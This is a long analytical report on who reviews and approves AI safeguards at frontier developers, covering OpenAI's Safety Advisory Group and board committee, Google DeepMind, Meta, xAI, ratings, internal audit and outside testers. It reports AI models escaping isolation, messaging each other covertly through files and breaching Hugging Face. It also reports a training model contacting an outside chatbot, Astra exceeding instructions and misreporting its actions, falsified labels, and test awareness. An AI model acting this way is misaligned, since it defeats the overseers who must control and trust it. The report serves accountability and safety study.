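Short terms bring in new people and make members less likely to grow too comfortable with the teams they review. But a member who opposes a major launch ten months into a one-year term must rely on the goodwill of the person who wanted the launch for reappointment two months later. A single three-year term, with no reappointment, would bring in new members without that pressure.

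Altman or the designee can also decide without the group. OpenAI explains that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it can't block a decision by prolonging debate. This rule is useful in an emergency. If a released model turned out to be helping people build weapons, the company would have to restrict it within hours, even if the group couldn't meet. But the rule isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer. OpenAI could let leadership tighten safeguards alone and still require the group's recommendation before any release.

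The framework also does not prevent Altman from designating an executive who is responsible for revenue. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion in their title by separating what the policy requires from what it only encourages or allows. That distinction matters for the final decision, because OpenAI commits not to deploy a highly capable model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the person who wants to deploy it can determine that they do.

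Employees provide a modest check on Altman's power to overrule the group. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Many people could therefore find out if Altman overruled the group, but they may not feel able to object, particularly since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 in a dispute over their handling of sensitive information.

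### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the board committee in May 2024, shortly after Jan Leike, who had led much of its long-term safety research, resigned. Leike had reached a "breaking point" with the company's leadership over its priorities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Altman was one of the committee's first members, alongside the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions as chief executive.

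In September 2024, Altman left the board committee and OpenAI made it independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and the fourth member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

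The committee gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that sells ChatGPT. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities and could have opposed the plan. They agreed not to, on several conditions:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation, and can order extra safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it.
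- Its chair doesn't sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation had a year to add a second director without a seat on the company's board.

The first condition goes further than the Preparedness Framework, under which the committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board can reverse a decision. The committee can now act alone, without waiting for the SAG to find a problem. On paper, it has more authority to stop a release than any other reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic, except the chief executives and probably Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

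Critics doubt that its members are independent enough to use it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment of the agreement's first year, notes that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. To reverse a release by a simple majority of the full board, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from at least four of the other nine. Even with Christiano on it, a committee of four would include at least two people who sit on both boards.

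Some directors also have financial interests in other companies. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. As a supplier of computing power, Cerebras gains when OpenAI grows, although one delayed model would probably make little difference to it.

The committee's access to information is a more practical worry. Authority may not be enough without it, since the Federal Aviation Administration had full authority to stop the 737 MAX and still certified the plane. The attorneys general required the Foundation to give the committee proper staff and resources, but in November 2025 a coalition called Not For Private Gain questioned whether a handful of part-time directors could do the job. The committee can demand reports from management, but it first has to know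 what to ask for. OpenAI's framework doesn't require Altman to tell the committee when he overrules the SAG, whereas Anthropic sends its board the internal critics' comments.

| | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Did they do their own analysis? | Not required; they can order more tests and ask for outside opinions | Not required; they can demand reports from management |
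| Whom do they answer to? | The chief executive, who appoints them | The Foundation's board, most of which also runs the company |
| Who pays them? | OpenAI, probably partly in shares | They aren't employees, but some directors have other financial ties to OpenAI |
| Can they stop a release? | No | Yes |

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had taken certain precautions, but he declined to say whether the committee had ever done so. Confidentiality may be justified for the details of a dangerous model, but it prevents outsiders from applying the test American bank supervisors proposed in 2011, looking for cases where the reviewers had changed something.

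### GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the missing approvals

OpenAI's best-documented disputes over safety approval began before the SAG existed. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve certain releases. That winter, according to the journalist Keach Hagey in *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and OpenAI's independent directors learned of this from an employee.

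A similar problem arose with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied giving that advice.

The directors removed Altman that November, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", according to the news site techyes. He returned within days. OpenAI later hired a law firm to investigate, and its March 2024 summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Hagey's account also relies heavily on people who took part in the dismissal, and Altman may have misunderstood what the joint board and the lawyers had decided.

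Nobody has suggested that the joint board examined the two remaining additions badly, because it hadn't approved them. The weakness was that the directors learned of its decisions through Altman, who wanted to launch. Managerial independence in IEEE's sense would have prevented this, because the joint board's findings wouldn't have passed through him first.

The current design fixes only part of this. The Safety Advisory Group's decisions are now on file, so a director who asks for the paperwork should get a clear answer, but directors still have to ask, as Toner did. If the group sent each recommendation to Altman and the board committee at the same time, directors would see it without first having to suspect a problem.

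### GPT-4o and the one-week test

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had an early version of the Preparedness Framework and a team to run the tests. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that the team had to compress its testing into about a week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. According to one employee, OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

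OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests, but that squeezing them in wasn't the best way to work and the company was rethinking its approach.

These accounts are compatible, because a team can run every test on its list and still have too little time to look into an odd result or devise a new test. Suppose testers have a 30% chance each week of finding a particular serious flaw. A one-week test would miss it 70% of the time, and a four-week test about 24% of the time. If the testers found nothing, both reports would read the same.

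This was a failure of managerial independence, because the people responsible for the launch controlled the reviewers' time. There's little evidence that it led to a wrong decision. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk, a level its rules allowed it to release, and nobody has linked the model to the kind of catastrophe the framework covers. But as with a bank's loan-default model during a boom, a year or two without incident can't show that the testing was good enough.

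The 2025 framework still has no minimum period for testing or for the SAG's review. In it, OpenAI also promised methods to keep up with more frequent releases, with automated tests on every covered model and deeper studies only when the SAG requests them. This makes sense if the automated tests are good, and it saves the group from reading hundreds of pages about a minor update. But if the SAG suspects the tests have missed something, it now has to request extra work while facing a deadline and a rule that discourages disruption.

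### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of July 2026 is harder to blame on a launch, because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities inside its own research network and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face.

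The models escaped through an internal service that supplied software packages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages there as files, and they used the same service to reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped working on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

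OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its best models and on the training runs it considered most dangerous. It didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. In effect, OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do where it chose not to monitor them.

Critics see deeper neglect at OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the agents escaped undetected and that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team just before the incident, the fourth safety-focused team it had lost in about two years. The company evidently kept some of that function, since its May 2026 governance document still refers to a head of preparedness. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and had two outside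 research groups publish their own reports.

A more independent SAG would probably not have prevented the breach. The Preparedness Framework covers planned releases and significant agents that staff use internally. It covers earlier stages of development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk there, so someone had to foresee the danger before the group had anything to review. An outsider with the same forecasts could easily have made the same mistake, and other companies did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic discovered its own models had also breached real systems during tests.

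Commercial pressure may still have played a part. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, and a research leader who has to give up that computing has a reason to believe that a given test is low risk. No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way before July, so the case is better treated as a failure of judgment and of a review process that started too late in a model's life.

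| Case | What went wrong | Failure of independence? | Failure of judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | Directors and executives reportedly heard of approvals or exemptions that nobody had given | Yes, in how decisions reached the directors | None known on the reviewers' part |
| GPT-4o | Leaders chose the launch date before testing | Yes, over the reviewers' time | None known |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI left some tests unmonitored and its isolation controls failed | None shown | Yes |

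### Astra and the rule to halt development

A second model tested the framework's strictest rule a few weeks later. The framework has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet written that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

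On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments more strictly, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its work as an agent, including in training. It paused any internal activity with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run.

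According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, there was enough evidence by 1 September to designate Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads "halt further development". OpenAI could argue that it specified new controls and stopped whatever fell short of them. A stricter reader would reply that all work on Astra should have stopped until the company had a complete Critical standard, and that OpenAI wrote the rules when it already had the model. The company did apply its rule for uncertain cases in good faith, at considerable sacrifice, by acting before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

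Neither of OpenAI's two August announcements identifies who decided that the new controls were good enough for work to continue; both refer only to "we". Under the framework, the SAG should have made a recommendation, and Altman or a designee should have decided.

### Who reviews each step under the newer rules

OpenAI promised in August to rewrite the Preparedness Framework but had apparently not published a new version by mid-November. On 10 November, the newest entries in its list of safety announcements did not include one. In the meantime, the company has supplemented the April 2025 version with several documents without changing who makes the final decision on a release.

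The first, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, predates the breach. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The newer document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

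OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this justification where they are "available and appropriate". For the decision, the document refers to the Preparedness Framework, under which Altman decides.

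The document also makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, responsible for overseeing severe risks there. They and the SSC see significant changes to the document. Directors of a subsidiary have their own legal duties, but the parent company usually appoints them, so these directors are unlikely to be much more independent of Altman than the SAG is.

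The August changes moved some authority to a much lower level. If the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. An on-call engineer can therefore interrupt a training run, even though the company's most senior safety committee can only advise against a launch. This difference makes some sense because a pause of a few hours costs far less than cancelling a product.

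The system was soon tested in practice. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, 日本時事新聞 reports. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was five times the company's own limit. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It later built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though this helps only after someone has given the order.

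At the end of September, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run. It treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

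Safety cases would move the review earlier, to the stage when the Hugging Face breach happened. They would also create a new kind of self-review if the researchers who wanted to continue a run wrote the argument for continuing it. A safety case needs a critic with enough time and access to look for omissions in the argument.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the most complete description of the new arrangements. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The SAG may examine the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them.

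| Step | Who reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a training run | Automated monitors and the teams they alert; safety documentation proposed | The alerted teams can pause a run; who approves a restart is unclear |
| From research to staff use | A safety review, which the SAG may examine | Altman or a designee for major new agents, under the 2025 framework; otherwise unclear |
| From staff use to release | A further safety review and, for covered models, the SAG's recommendation | Altman or a designee; the SSC can halt the release |

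The review before staff use is an improvement. Once a model leaves the research environment, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. A model that misbehaves with this access could do serious harm months before any launch committee meets. But "may examine" is a weaker commitment than "must examine", especially when leadership can bypass the group anyway. Outside assessors now also work inside the company, but so far only as a pilot.

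The SAG can't stop a launch, but it did gain one decision of its own. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an account of a safety incident, and if staff disagree, the SAG decides. This gives it some power to embarrass the company after a launch.

OpenAI has shown since the breach that it will hold back a finished product. On 28 September it announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned because its own researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Tests had found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026).

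This is the clearest public case of internal reviewers at OpenAI affecting a release, and it happened the day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. Neither report says whether the SAG recommended the delay, whether Altman would have launched without it, or whether the board committee stepped in. OpenAI could publish the answers without revealing anything dangerous about the model.

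## Review bodies at Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

Anthropic and OpenAI identify the people who approve a release, but those people also help run the company. Google DeepMind requires an approval but doesn't name the body that gives it. Meta names two executives, who decide after a risk review that involves product teams. The leading Chinese developers haven't published safety frameworks, so outsiders know even less about who judges their safeguards.

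### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets danger thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for Google's most advanced models. If a model reaches one, staff design safeguards, test them, assess the residual risk and write a safety case. The framework doesn't specify which team does this work.

Google DeepMind's framework allows a model to be released to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the safety case and residual risk acceptable. The framework does not prevent an executive responsible for Gemini's revenue from filling that role. The approval requirement could therefore be a weaker check than OpenAI's arrangement, even though OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations.

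Google DeepMind's framework sets no number for "acceptable". Reviewers may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get access, and how often people have misused similar models. They may also count it in the model's favour if a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't require board approval or a public announcement when it relies on that argument.

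The review also has two gaps in coverage. A small group of trusted outside testers can get a model before anyone has fully assessed its dangerous capabilities, if the governance function accepts the risk. For misuse, such as help with weapons, the framework requires the review only before external release, so Google's own staff could use the model without it.

Google DeepMind used to disclose more about who the approvers were. In February 2025, it announced that a "corporate governance body" would review each safety case and that general release would depend on that body's approval (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, that month's framework named three councils that could approve the company's plans for responding to a dangerous capability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility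 and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.1 of the framework names none of them.

If several bodies can approve a safety case, whoever decides which one is "appropriate" is choosing the reviewer. Factories in Gujarat similarly chose their own auditors under the old audit system. There is no evidence that Gemini's managers make this choice at Google, but the framework doesn't rule it out.

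Google's *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The forum is probably all or part of the framework's "governance function", though Google hasn't confirmed this. Google also hasn't disclosed who sits on the forum, whether its members answer to the people who run Gemini, or whether a senior executive can overrule it.

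At Google, the Launch Review forum considers the model, while other forums and centralised risk reviews consider the many applications that use it. A product team that wants to put an approved model into a web browser faces a second review. The second review helps with risks that depend on the product, but the first still takes place inside the laboratory that built the model. Google describes Gemini 3 as "developed in close partnership with internal safety and security teams". If members of those teams also advised the forum on whether the safeguards were good enough, they were reviewing their own work.

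Splitting the review can also leave some safeguards unchecked. Some of Google's safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, sit outside the model. The forum might approve a model assuming that every application will run the filter, while an application's reviewers might assume that the forum has already dealt with weapons risks. Somebody then has to check that the filter is running in each product.

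Directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit with senior Google managers on the AGI Futures Council, which advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of highly capable AI. Google doesn't describe the council as having any say over individual launches.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI praises the new version for tightening security and for tracking some risks before they become severe. But he or she criticises the framework's one-paragraph governance section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The section does mention escalation procedures. An employee who opposed a launch would presumably learn what these are, but outsiders can't tell whether they lead to someone independent of the launch.

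### Meta's two executives

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They first assign the model a danger level based on tests of a version without safeguards. Staff then add safeguards and assess the residual risk, usually by working through how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

Unusually, "the relevant research and/or product teams" then review this assessment, and a multidisciplinary team joins them "as needed". Read literally, this wording allows the product team to be the only reviewer. At Larkfield, L4's product manager and the people who built its classifier would be among the standard reviewers, while reviewers from elsewhere in the company would be optional.

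It is reasonable for Meta to consult these teams, because they know how people will use the model. The teams don't make the decision, and every new launch at Meta also has to pass a company-wide risk review. But reviewers who have a commercial interest and a stake in their own work add little to what the two executives already know.

The executives aren't independent of each other. The director works for the Chief AI Officer, who also provides the director's staff, money and computing power. One passage of the framework lets either of them approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under either passage, the Chief AI Officer could apparently release a model that the director wanted to hold back.

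Meta's board oversees the company's compliance with product rules and regulations, but its framework gives the board no stated power over a release. Meta is also developing a way for staff to report breaches of the framework confidentially. All reports would ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer and the director, among others, including reports about decisions those two had made.

Meta promises fuller explanations. It has committed to publishing a preparedness report for each major release, covering its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for deploying the model. The report must also describe the internal process that led to the recommendation to deploy, and explain any redactions as far as Meta safely can. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented Meta's new framework together with the report for a model called Muse Spark. Such reports give outsiders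 something specific to criticise, but they can't make the reviewers independent.

### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI replaced its framework on 30 June 2026. The new one requires a finding that risk is acceptable, including a safety margin, before public release (xAI, 2026). The rules for that finding don't specify who makes it. xAI also assigns "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents. This is first-line work in the three lines model, so a risk owner who also judged whether the risk was low enough would be reviewing their own performance.

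The previous version, from August 2025, was weaker. The Future of Life Institute found that it named no decision-maker, adviser, auditor or oversight body, and that it allowed for the benefits of a release to outweigh a risk revealed by testing.

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers, have no public framework. All three have signed a Chinese industry pledge that asks companies to appoint a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams. Z.ai, the only one of them to answer the institute's survey, reported a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks and on safety classifiers. Z.ai hasn't disclosed who decides whether the safeguards these staff build are good enough.

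| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI (August 2025 framework) | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safeguard assessment? | Undisclosed | Staff under the Director of Alignment and Risk | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who decides? | The Launch Review forum, according to Google | The Chief AI Officer or the director | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Did the reviewers do their own analysis? | Undisclosed | Not required; the two executives can order more tests | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
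| Whom do they answer to? | Undisclosed | The director answers to the Chief AI Officer; product teams to their own managers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who pays them? | Presumably Google; bonuses and shares undisclosed | Meta; bonuses and shares undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Can they stop a release? | Yes, by withholding approval; whether executives can overrule them is undisclosed | The Chief AI Officer can; the reviewing teams can't | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
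| Is a board involved? | Some Alphabet directors sit on an advisory council | General oversight, with no stated power over releases | No role described | Undisclosed |

### What the ratings measure

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, turned standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used these criteria to score the frameworks of twelve companies. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

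For risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits the process, the median score was 20%. A hypothetical company that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 75%, compared with 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet. That seems right, since a company can give someone the power to stop a launch without any advance in the science of testing models. The immaturity of that science is therefore a poor excuse for a low governance score.

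In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Stelling and colleagues credited no other company with such a role, including Amazon, whose framework is listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

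For these percentages, Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made a commitment in writing, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company whose framework gave a chief risk officer a veto would score better than one whose head of safety had blocked three launches without written authority, even if the risk officer approved everything. The scores are also out of date for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which have all replaced their frameworks since the study.

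The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index assesses nine companies on more than their frameworks. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
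| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The column headings are a little misleading. Three of the four indicators under "governance and accountability" concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. Safeguard review arrangements come under "safety frameworks", where risk governance is one of four indicators. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, but if they weighted them equally, risk governance would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall grade. Raising that indicator from an F to an A would add only about 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, which wouldn't lift Google DeepMind from a C to a C+.

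The experts' written comments are more useful here than the grades. They criticised Google DeepMind for a lack of clear decision-making authority, and the institute recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. The institute also concludes that outsiders cannot tell which body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Its entry on who makes decisions at Google DeepMind relies on the framework and doesn't mention the Launch Review forum, which Google had described four months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The omission doesn't undermine the criticism, because Google has published so little about the forum, but it shows that a rating can depend on which document the raters consult.

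Agreement between the two ratings is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade the frameworks. Neither group could inspect a company's records, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A low grade is therefore good evidence that a company hasn't explained its arrangements, but weaker evidence that the arrangements are bad. A high grade can't establish that the company's reviewers ever changed a release.

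### The case for internal audit

An internal auditor could inspect the records that outside raters can't see. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett (2023) argues that every leading developer should have an internal audit team. As in the three lines model, the team would report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

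Schuett argues that auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk than it gets from executives who want to launch, and give employees somewhere to take concerns outside their own chain of command. More broadly, he argues that AI developers needn't invent a new institution when other industries already have one. He claims only that adopting it would be an obvious first step, not that it would be sufficient.

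At Larkfield, an auditor could find out whether the safeguards team had run five analyses and reported only one, whether the review committee had enough time to read the report, and whether anybody had checked that a promised second classifier was running. Auditors also routinely look for missing approvals, like the one for the GPT-4 test in India.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three kinds of audit. Model audits test a model's dangerous abilities and the classifiers around it. System audits check whether protections such as access controls and monitoring work in live use. Governance audits look at who can approve, escalate or override a decision.

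An audit of systems might have caught the gap in Anthropic's screening of its contractors' conversations. An auditor could have sampled conversations from each type of account and checked whether the classifier had run, without having to settle a difficult question about acceptable risk.

Schuett himself raises the main objections. Audits slow companies down, which matters when they compete on speed. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would be released between annual audits. They think the problem is most serious for audits of models, which can delay a launch and go out of date as soon as attackers find new methods. Governance changes slowly, and auditing it is cheap and needn't delay anything.

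But the cheapest audits don't show whether a safeguard is adequate. An auditor with little technical training can confirm that the committee approved a 95% target for the classifier, but judging whether 95% was high enough takes the same scarce expertise as the original review. Schuett accepts that the benefits of auditing depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work.

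The need for secrecy makes independent review harder. Auditors need access to test results, logs and perhaps code to judge technical claims, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a chief auditor on the developer's staff brings in outside specialists and limits what each can see.

Senior management can also capture the auditors, for instance by influencing their budget or their next job. Reporting to the board helps only if the board is willing to act against management, which is less likely at a founder-dominated company. Banks' models understated risk even though banks have long had internal auditors.

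Schuett cites studies of other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have both. Still, the friction objection is weak against an annual audit of governance, and the risk of capture is a reason to protect the chief auditor's job, not to go without a chief auditor. An internal audit team would do its own analysis and answer to the board, while most internal reviewers at these companies don't do both. But the company would still pay the team, and the team couldn't stop a release.

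Few developers have committed to an internal audit function. Seven of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored zero for involving internal audit. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, or in the framework xAI has since replaced. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it cited only Anthropic's yearly compliance review and OpenAI's security audits, both done by outsiders.

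Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Alphabet and Meta very probably have internal auditors who check their accounts and financial controls. They haven't disclosed whether those auditors also examine decisions about AI safeguards. Meta comes closest to disclosing this, with an "internal governance function" that periodically reviews how it manages risk. But this team also oversees product teams' compliance, which is second-line work, and Meta doesn't specify whether the team reports to the board.

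## Reviewers from outside the company

A company pays its internal auditors, even those who report to the board, but outside reviewers can be paid by someone else. AI developers already use many outsiders, but most of them test models or attack safeguards, and very few have judged whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

### Testing, attacking and judging

To review the adequacy of Larkfield's safeguards, someone has to read the whole safeguards report and ask whether 95% was a sensible target and whether Larkfield overlooked a route to harm. A laboratory that measures how much L4 helps a novice make a biological weapon is testing the model, and hired attackers who try to get dangerous answers past the classifier are testing the safeguards. Both can do excellent work without asking either question.

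Outside testers typically get a nearly finished model shortly before launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave GPT-5's testers early versions of the model and selected results from its own tests. Some testers also got versions with fewer safeguards. Several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

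Outside reviewers rarely have long to test a model. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods disclosed up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its results. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), gives a more recent figure in *Scheming research*.

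| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |

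These figures don't establish a trend, because the testers did different work and many developers disclose no dates. But all are below 20 business days, the minimum appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier OpenAI model. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the three-day window, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

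If Astra had recognised only the tests it remarked on, and behaved perfectly in those, its measured rate would have fallen by roughly half. That can't explain a drop from 36% to 0.17%. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and three days leaves little time to design tests it can't recognise.

A launch may go ahead even if an outside tester declines to give an assessment. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It declined to provide a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. OpenAI's framework makes outside testing optional, and Anthropic's policy calls for it only "as appropriate", so neither requires the company to delay a release until outside testers have finished.

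People who attack safeguards need the model with its protections switched on, and preferably a version without them for comparison. The time they get also varies. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for several weeks. As miclchen points out, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so the team was external to OpenAI but not financially independent of it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of attacks.

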